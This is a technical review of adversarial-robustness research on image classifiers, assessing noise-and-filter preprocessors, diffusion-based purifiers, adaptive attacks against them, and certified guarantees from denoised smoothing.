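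Stalder and colleagues rightly trained their own baselines for the three smaller comparisons, but those baselines were weak. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the recipe and reported robust accuracy of 63.35% with WRN-28-10 after 400 epochs and 67.31% after 2,400. Stalder and colleagues reached only 61.60% and 64.40% when they reran it, and do not know why. Chance is an unlikely reason, since five of Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs varied by only about 0.12 points. Compared with the published baselines, the 20/80 preprocessor gains 3.9 and 3.6 points instead of 5.6 and 6.5, and its clean accuracy is 2.9 and 1.9 points lower.

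The 71.41% baseline for the largest network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. That network was trained on 150 million synthetic images, while Stalder and colleagues used 50 million, so the difference in data favours the baseline. The preprocessor's gain of 1.6 points came with a 2.9-point loss of clean accuracy.

Stalder and colleagues observe that the gains shrink with larger networks and longer training. They suggest that accuracy may be approaching its maximum of about 90%, or that large networks learn similar transformations on their own. Under randomised AutoAttack, the gains shrink less consistently. After 400 epochs, the 10/50 preprocessor added 4.1 points on WRN-28-4 but only 2.1 on the wider WRN-28-10. With the 20/80 preprocessor, however, longer training raised the gain on WRN-28-10 from 5.6 to 6.5 points. The largest network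 gained only 1.6 points, but its baseline also used different data and training code.

According to Stalder and colleagues, their largest network ranks second on AutoAttack and third overall. The second place depends on the 74.32% measured with the attack that ignores the noise, and RobustBench does not admit random defences. One reason, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), is that a random system can classify the same image differently each time, so its robust accuracy does not mean quite the same thing as a deterministic system's.

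### How strong were the attacks?

Even the randomised figures may overstate the preprocessor's benefit. According to *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026), AutoAttack's version for random defences consists of APGD with the cross-entropy and DLR losses. It lacks the targeted attacks, which are often the strongest part of the standard version used on the baselines. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, accuracy under an untargeted PGD attack on a similar loss is about 1 point higher than under standard AutoAttack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and 1.5 points higher in Ye and colleagues' tests. If Stalder and colleagues used the version for random defences, the difference in attacks could explain nearly all of the largest network's gain, but not the 6.5-point gain on WRN-28-10.

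Stalder and colleagues also built an attack, TABPDA, against their own defence. It runs the image through the filter without noise and treats the result as the preprocessor's average output, so it doesn't need to sample the noise repeatedly. They tested the two smaller Wide ResNets with TABPDA, PGD with EOT and two versions of APGD. The preprocessor improved robust accuracy by at least 5.5 points under each attack at the standard budget, which they take as evidence that much of the gain is real. At larger budgets, the preprocessor's advantage grew under the other attacks but not under TABPDA, so they suspect that the filter masks gradients to some extent.

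TABPDA is too weak to settle the question. On Imagenet10 with noise and filter, accuracy was 39.0% under TABPDA and 37.1% under PGD with EOT. TABPDA was weaker even on the network with no preprocessor (16.1% against 11.5%). Its central approximation would be exact for a linear filter, but the bilateral filter is not linear. Near an edge, noise sometimes brings the colours on the two sides close enough for the filter to mix them, so the average of many filtered noisy pictures differs from the filtered clean picture.

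The training attack has a related weakness, since it was ordinary PGD and did not average over the noise. Stalder and colleagues think that gradient masking hindered the attack and that training with a better one might raise robustness further. ME-Net's training had the same flaw, and combining ME-Net with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

Because of the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe, the trained classifiers should also be attacked without the preprocessor. A version with fixed noise would be another useful control. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) made deterministic versions of three random defences and found them about as robust under PGD as the originals.

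### An independent reproduction

Ye and colleagues trained a WRN-28-4 with noise, the bilateral filter and one million synthetic images as a baseline for their own defence. Across three training runs, the model averaged 85.83% clean accuracy and 59.40% under randomised AutoAttack with 20 draws per step. Stalder and colleagues had reported 86.32% and 62.36%.

The reproduced network is only 1.1 points above Stalder and colleagues' 58.28% baseline, and the missing targeted attacks could explain that lead. Ye and colleagues did not train a matching network without the preprocessor, so their experiment does not directly measure how much the preprocessor helps. They also had less reason to tune a rival method than their own.

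Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the noise alone. A WRN-28-4 trained with TRADES and no synthetic images kept 46.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 at test time lowered this to 39.04%. A network trained from scratch with the noise and some small extra modules reached 45.95%, so the noise did not improve robustness even when adversarial training included it. This experiment used weaker noise than Stalder and colleagues did, and no filter.

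Ye and colleagues' method, DIGN, freezes an adversarially trained network and trains only small modules that adjust its internal activations to the noise. They report 69.99% accuracy under randomised AutoAttack, and 76.11% with 50 filter passes added at test time. The higher figure would put a network with about 6 million parameters and no synthetic training images above the 73.71% of RobustBench's leader.

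The unfiltered version's results make this hard to believe. Under PGD, its accuracy fell from 74.90% with 5 draws per step to 68.67% with 30, and was still falling. When Ye and colleagues removed the noise, the network's accuracy was only 37.38%, lower than before they added the modules.

Their gradient measurements help to explain the high scores. An attacker who averages the gradient over $K$ draws of the noise estimates the mean gradient $\mu$ with an expected squared error of $V/K$, where $V$ is the variance of the gradient around $\mu$. For DIGN, the cosine between the gradients from two draws averages 0.00095. If the gradients have similar lengths, $V$ is about 1,000 times $\|\mu\|^2$, so the squared error after 20 draws is still about 50 times $\|\mu\|^2$. For noise without the modules, the cosine is 0.43, and 20 draws reduce the squared error to about 7% of $\|\mu\|^2$.

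With the filter, DIGN's accuracy under PGD fell by only 0.8 points between 5 and 30 draws, which Ye and colleagues interpret as greater stability. But its accuracy was 75.69% under Square Attack, slightly lower than the 76.11% under the gradient attacks. On Mądry and colleagues' network, accuracy was nine points higher under Square Attack than under AutoAttack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so the fact that it matched the white-box attacks on DIGN suggests that the filtered gradients are still a poor guide to finding adversarial examples.

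### Savings in computation

The preprocessor adds little computation. An adversarial training step for these networks takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for ordinary training, and ten filter passes add only 0.2% to a forward pass through WRN-28-4. Running time can increase by more than this. Ye and colleagues' filter and modules together raised the time per image from 1.04 to 1.36 milliseconds.

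The larger claim is that the preprocessor makes it possible to reach a given robust accuracy with less training. Stalder and colleagues put the saving at 2 to 8 times in one place and up to 15 times in another, and elsewhere say that their networks need 15 to 50% of the usual computation. They fitted robust accuracy $A$ against training computation $C$, the number of arithmetic operations:

$$A = a \log C + b$$

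With the preprocessor, $a$ is 3.25 and $b$ is 8.53; for earlier work without it, they are 4.21 and −14.98. These values make sense only if the logarithm is base 10. Training WRN-28-4 took about $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations, for which the base-10 fit gives 67% accuracy, close to the measured 67.24%. But Stalder and colleagues' formula for converting accuracy back into computation uses powers of $e$. By that formula, reaching 73% accuracy with the preprocessor takes 35% of the computation that earlier work needed, whereas using powers of 10 gives 9%.

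The corrected saving is too high because the fit uses accuracies from standard AutoAttack. Comparing the randomised figures with the line for earlier work gives savings of about 2.6 times for WRN-28-4, 7 times for the WRN-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs and 4 times for the largest network. The WRN-28-10 with the 10/50 preprocessor shows no saving.

These estimates depend heavily on the strength of the attack. On the line for earlier work, each additional percentage point of robust accuracy corresponds to 1.7 times as much computation. With Ye and colleagues' figure of 59.40% for robust accuracy, a WRN-28-4 trained for 400 epochs would need about twice as much computation as earlier work for the same robustness.

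## Learned purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers

Stalder and colleagues' preprocessor adds noise to a picture and then smooths it with a fixed filter. A learned purifier replaces the filter with a neural network trained to clean pictures. Purifiers change only the input, so their designers often present them as a natural addition to adversarial training. But Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested five defences that add computation at test time to a robust classifier. Four made the classifier less robust and the fifth made no difference.

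### Adding noise and running a denoiser backwards

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this kind. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure starts from the attacked picture instead of pure noise:

1. It adds a limited amount of Gaussian noise ξ to the input $x_a$:

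$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\xi, \qquad \alpha = e^{-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds}$$

The function β sets how quickly the noise grows, and $t^*$, between 0 and 1, sets when to stop.

2. It then runs the denoiser backwards from $t^*$ to 0 in small steps of length Δ:

$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big(x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big)\Delta + \sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;\xi$$

The network $s_\theta$ estimates the direction in which a picture at the current noise level becomes more probable. Each step moves the picture in that direction and adds a little fresh noise.

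3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses $t^* = 0.1$ and steps of 0.001, so each picture takes 100 denoising steps. With the usual schedule, in which β rises from 0.1 to 20, α is 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 colour levels, compared with 46 for Stalder and colleagues' preprocessor.

More noise hides more of the attack but also more of the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that as the noise grows, the distribution of attacked pictures never moves further from that of clean ones. This is true of any two sets of pictures, including cats and dogs, so it does not show that the attack disappears before the content does. They also bounded the distance between the purified picture $\hat x$ and the clean original. For an attack δ, with high probability,

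$$\|\hat x - x\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C + \gamma\,C_s, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

where $C_s$ depends on the denoiser and $C$ on the number of colour values. The right-hand side is never smaller than the attack itself, so the bound cannot show that purification removes any of it. On CIFAR-10 the bound is also very loose. $C$ is at least 78 and the second term at least 26, while the largest attack at 8/255 has a length of about 3.5 on the same scale.

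The evidence for DiffPure comes from testing it against attacks. With a WideResNet-28-10, Nie and colleagues report 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. The best adversarially trained network of that design without extra data reached 65.24% under attack. Nie and colleagues attacked only 512 images because each attack is slow, which gives a sampling error of about 2 points.

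Purification also isn't tied to one type of attack. A ResNet-50 trained on L∞ adversarial examples kept 49.0% accuracy against L∞ attacks but only 4.8% against an attack that shifts pixels sideways. DiffPure kept 70.0% and 55.0%, respectively.

Running the same denoiser without fresh noise at each step raised clean accuracy slightly, to 90.79%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 39.86%. The researchers think the randomness makes the system more robust. However, randomness also makes gradients noisier and the attack weaker, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

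### What it costs to attack a purifier

An adaptive attack needs the gradient through all 100 denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows linearly with the number of steps, and a graphics card soon runs out of memory. Evaluators have tried several workarounds, some of which inflated the results.

The method that takes the least compute is BPDA with the identity function, which left DiffPure with 81.40% accuracy. Nie and colleagues got their lower figure of 70.64% with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation, without storing intermediate results. But the adjoint method is sensitive to numerical errors. Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024) note in *LightPure* that attacks using it leave higher accuracy than attacks with exact gradients, so it overstates robustness.

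In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attack a purifier by differentiating through a shortened version of it, then test the resulting images on the full purifier. For a purifier that runs four rounds of 36 denoising steps, the shortened version uses six steps per round. They found that PGD with EOT on such a version succeeds more often than AutoAttack. The choice of attack can also change which type of defence performs better. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), adversarial training did better than purification under PGD with EOT but worse under AutoAttack.

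An older purifier shows how large the error can be. It adds noise once, cleans the image in ten steps, and averages the classifier's output over ten such runs. Its designers reported 69.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a BPDA attack that approximated the purifier with the identity function. Croce and colleagues pointed out that the approximation was unnecessary, because the purifier is a chain of networks with ordinary gradients. Ten attack steps, each using exact gradients averaged over 200 draws, reduced accuracy to 33.7%.

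### Purifiers on top of adversarial training

In *AID-Purifier*, Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021) tested two purifiers in front of several classifiers and reported results for all four cells of the comparison. Their own purifier uses a small second network that takes features from two layers of the classifier and estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. The purifier then changes the input with PGD steps that lower this probability. On CIFAR-10, it takes ten steps of 2/255 and stays within 8/255 of the original input. The other is PixelDefend, the generative purifier that Athalye and colleagues had tested.

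These are their CIFAR-10 results under the most successful of four attacks. AVmixup is a form of adversarial training that blends clean and attacked pictures.

| Classifier | No purifier | AID-Purifier | PixelDefend | Both purifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 1.35% | 29.41% | 35.82% |
| Mądry and colleagues' training | 51.64% | 52.65% | 54.75% | 55.07% |
| TRADES | 55.32% | 56.05% | 56.68% | 57.22% |
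| AVmixup | 46.44% | 49.13% | 51.83% | 53.33% |

PixelDefend and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training are partly redundant, with an interaction of −26.3 points. AID-Purifier's interaction with the same training is only −0.3 points, because AID-Purifier does almost nothing alone. A third purifier, Defense-GAN, conflicted with adversarial training even in these tests, lowering accuracy from 51.64% to 18.29%.

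Most of these attacks targeted the classifier alone, and Hwang and colleagues then passed the attacked images through the purifier. They also tried an attack that raised the classifier's loss while keeping the second network's loss low, but it did not compute gradients through the ten purifying steps. According to Croce and colleagues, this attack was no more effective than those on the classifier alone, although knowledge of the second network should help an attacker.

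Croce and colleagues attacked the classifier and the purifier together, using APGD with BPDA on 1,000 pictures:

| System and attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| With AID-Purifier, attack on the classifier only | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| With AID-Purifier, attack on both | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

On both CIFAR datasets, an apparent gain became a loss of more than 5 points. The purifier did help on SVHN, but the classifier there was unusually poor, with only 67.39% clean accuracy in Hwang and colleagues' tests. Croce and colleagues say standard adversarial training can reach 86% clean accuracy and over 40% under attack, so a properly trained classifier alone would beat the poor classifier and purifier together.

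Two diffusion-based purifiers have been tested with robust classifiers against weaker attacks. Nie and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained WideResNet and report a gain under AutoAttack, but they again relied on adjoint gradients. Khalili and colleagues' purifier, designed for mobile devices, adds noise once and removes it in a single pass through a generator, which makes it about ten times as fast as DiffPure. In front of an adversarially trained classifier, it slightly raised robust accuracy and slightly lowered clean accuracy against an attacker with only partial knowledge of the system. Khalili and colleagues consider this the most realistic case for a car or a drone, where an attacker is unlikely to see the system's internal values. The test does not show whether the combination helps against a white-box attacker.

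### Retests of five combinations

AID-Purifier is one of nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined, all of which run an iterative procedure on every test picture. Five sat on top of a robust classifier:

| What the defence does to each picture | Classifier alone | With defence, as reported | With defence, retested | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its features through a layer that settles into a stable state | 53.9% | 57.76% | 52.2% | 2× |
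| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 63.0% | 65.70% | 61.0% | 46× |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Lowers the estimated probability of an attack (AID-Purifier) | 49.3% | 52.65% | 43.8% | 40× |
| Makes its features agree across random crops and colour changes | 59.4% | 63.83% | 58.4% | 407× |

None of the claimed gains remained. Most of the losses are small, and with 1,000 images a difference of a point or two could be chance, but these results don't justify making the classifier up to 407 times slower.

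The third defence could not have worked even in principle, because it changes the picture to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already predicted. This almost never changes the label, so the system is wrong on the same pictures that fool the classifier alone. But it raises the confidence scores so high everywhere that attacks relying on them stall. Croce and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the final label, and accuracy under that attack was the same 66.6% with or without the defence.

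Part of the inflation in accuracy elsewhere arises because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original picture when an attack fails or when the classifier was already wrong. Attacks on a robust classifier fail on most pictures, so evaluators who ran AutoAttack on the classifier and passed the results to the full defence were mostly testing it on clean pictures. For the first defence in the table, this procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues also passed on the failed perturbations, accuracy fell to 52.2%. A perturbation that nearly fools the classifier may succeed once the defence has changed the picture slightly.

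The other four defences protected classifiers with little or no robustness of their own. Three raised accuracy from 0%, to 5.6% (at a perturbation budget of only 2/255), 3.7% and 33.7%, and the fourth raised it from 7.7% to 12.6%. A purifier can therefore add some robustness to a classifier that has none and still reduce the robustness of one that is already robust.

### How a preprocessor lowers robustness

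Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, had found the same harm with three learned denoisers, APE-G, HGD and NRP, and looked for the cause. They put each denoiser in front of adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked the denoiser and classifier together with 40-step PGD at 8/255. Two rows show results for their remedy, JATP.

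| Preprocessor | Clean accuracy, Mądry and colleagues' training | PGD, Mądry and colleagues' training | PGD, MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% | 48.54% |
| APE-G | 82.54% | 27.35% | 34.34% |
| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% | 10.97% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% | 21.32% |
| JATP | 83.65% | 41.65% | 46.75% |
| JATP, with a classifier that trained alongside it | 82.45% | 43.89% | 48.29% |

HGD removed more than four fifths of the classifier's robustness. This loss did not show up in clean accuracy, which stayed within 0.3 points for all three denoisers.

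Zhou and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the denoisers were trained on adversarial examples made against the classifier alone. These examples stay fixed as the denoiser trains, so its training never includes attacks aimed at the denoiser itself. Retraining two of the denoisers on attacks against the denoiser and classifier together made them more robust but did not undo all the harm.

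The second cause is that a denoiser is itself a deep network, which an attacker can push into producing a badly distorted picture. In one test, the average L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes in colour values) between the attacked pictures and the originals was 7.51 before denoising and 18.68 after. Part of the latter distance may come from changes the denoiser makes to any picture, but it clearly wasn't restoring the originals.

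The earlier bound $m/(Lc)$ shows why a robust classifier suffers from this. Adversarial training lowers $L$, the factor by which the classifier multiplies a change to its input, at least for changes of up to 8 levels. If the preprocessor multiplies the attacker's change by $c = 2.5$, the classifier receives a much larger change than it was trained on. People usually hope that preprocessing will keep $c$ below 1, but nothing in the training of these three denoisers ensured this for an attack on the whole chain.

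JATP, short for joint adversarial training based preprocessing, trains the preprocessor $g$ adversarially and leaves the classifier frozen. For each picture $x$, it searches for the permitted picture $x'$ that most changes the classifier's internal features after preprocessing. It then updates $g$ to lower

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\big) + 5\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,D + 3\,\|g(x')-x\|_2$$

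where $p_k$ is the probability that the whole chain gives class $k$, and $D$ is the squared difference between the internal features of the two preprocessed pictures. The first two terms reward the right answer on the attacked picture and penalise confidence in any wrong one. The third keeps the features steady, mainly for pictures that the chain finds hard even without an attack. The last keeps the output close to the clean original, which helps the preprocessor work with classifiers other than the one it trained with.

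Adversarially training the preprocessor brought robust accuracy back to within two points of the classifier alone. When Zhou and colleagues trained the preprocessor together with one classifier and then moved it to the others, it gained 0.6 points in one case in the table and lost 0.25 in the other. Adversarial training of the preprocessor removes the conflict but leaves the two defences redundant. The largest gain was about a point of clean accuracy, from the version with a frozen classifier.

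*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) fine-tunes a generative purifier on adversarial examples. *ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists AToP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under randomised AutoAttack as 72.85%, compared with 70.64% for DiffPure. A 2.2-point lead under an attack that works poorly on purifiers is weak evidence that the purifier became more robust. The comparison also does not include an adversarially trained classifier.

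### Attacks that carry over from one purifier to another

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether purifiers fail on different perturbations, in which case an attacker would need to know which one a system uses. On 500 ImageNet-style pictures at 4/255, they ran plain PGD (40 steps, five draws per step) against a single stand-in, a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. They then tried the resulting pictures on eight other purifiers in front of the same classifier, without using those purifiers' gradients or outputs.

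| Purifier | Errors after PGD on the classifier alone | Errors after the attack on the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian filter | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The last five are diffusion purifiers, two of them from 2025. Wang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 80.4%, which includes the classifier without a purifier. For the eight purifiers alone, the average is 79.5%, up from 16.5% for the attack that ignored purification. The attack did not cause all of these errors, since the purified systems also misclassified 2 to 13% of the clean pictures. The selection was supposed to keep only pictures that every system classified correctly.

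How often the pictures fooled DiffPure depended heavily on the attack used to build them. Those built using BPDA with the identity function succeeded only 15.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that the identity function is a poor stand-in for a diffusion purifier, which redraws even a clean picture, whereas a filter returns something close to its input. Four other recent attacks that use the same three-step purifier fooled DiffPure on 47 to 60% of pictures.

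These results also cast doubt on the comparisons in *ZeroPur*, whose purifier needs no training. Liu and colleagues report 82.76% accuracy for it under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, well above the 73.71% of the top RobustBench entry, with a classifier trained without adversarial examples. On ImageNet at 4/255, they also report 60.35% for a plain Gaussian blur in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. When Wang and colleagues attacked through a Gaussian filter at the same budget, they fooled the system on every image. The AutoAttack figures in *ZeroPur* therefore probably come from attacks that ignored the preprocessing.

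Attacks transferred much less often between adversarially trained classifiers. Images built to fool one of four such classifiers fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average. This low rate partly reflects how hard these classifiers are to fool, since direct attacks succeeded on only 14 to 42% of images. Between adversarially trained image encoders in a visual question-answering system, attacks transferred 6 to 12% of the time, while direct attacks succeeded about 13% of the time. Transferred attacks on these encoders therefore succeeded at 43 to 91% of the rate of direct attacks.

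Wang and colleagues did not test whether attacks built against purifiers transfer to adversarially trained classifiers, which is the important question for combining the two defences. Every purifier they tested had an ordinary classifier behind it. Their closest evidence comes from two versions of ResNet-50 without purifiers. Adversarial images built on the ordinary version fooled the adversarially trained version 0.4% of the time, and images built on the adversarially trained version fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

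Attacks on a purified ordinary classifier may therefore fail on a robust classifier too. That would help a system that randomly picks one of the two for each image. It would help much less when the purifier feeds the robust classifier, because a white-box attacker can build a new perturbation against the whole chain, as Zhou and colleagues did.

### Guarantees from denoised smoothing

Every robust accuracy so far is an upper limit, which a better attack could lower. Randomized smoothing gives a lower limit. For a whole classifier, the system takes a vote over noisy copies of the picture instead of averaging their features. If the classifier gives the winning answer on a share $p$ of all possible copies with noise of standard deviation σ, and $p$ is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

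$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% guarantees a radius of 0.32, and 99% guarantees 0.58. The system has to estimate $p$ from thousands of noisy copies per picture, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes $p$ small. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) therefore puts a learned denoiser in front of the classifier. The theorem holds for any function that receives the noisy image, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together, even if each is fragile alone.

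Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. They choose the time $t$ at which the model expects noise of strength σ and remove all the noise in one step:

$$\hat x = \frac{x_t + (1-\alpha)\,s_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" combines a pretrained diffusion model with a pretrained classifier, as DiffPure does, but it denoises many noisy copies of the input in one step each and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. Without further training of either network, this method achieved 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet for L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method.

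The guarantee is consistent with the successful attacks on diffusion purifiers because it covers much smaller changes. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, so a change with an L2 length of 0.5 can alter all of them by only a third of a level. Wang and colleagues' attacks could change each value by 4 levels.

Training the classifier on denoised images strengthens the guarantee. When Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier this way, certified accuracy rose by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the radius. The formula for $R$ stays the same, but $p$ rises because the classifier makes fewer mistakes on denoised images. An adversarially trained classifier would strengthen the guarantee only if it also made fewer such mistakes, because the formula does not account for resistance to perturbations that an attacker chooses.
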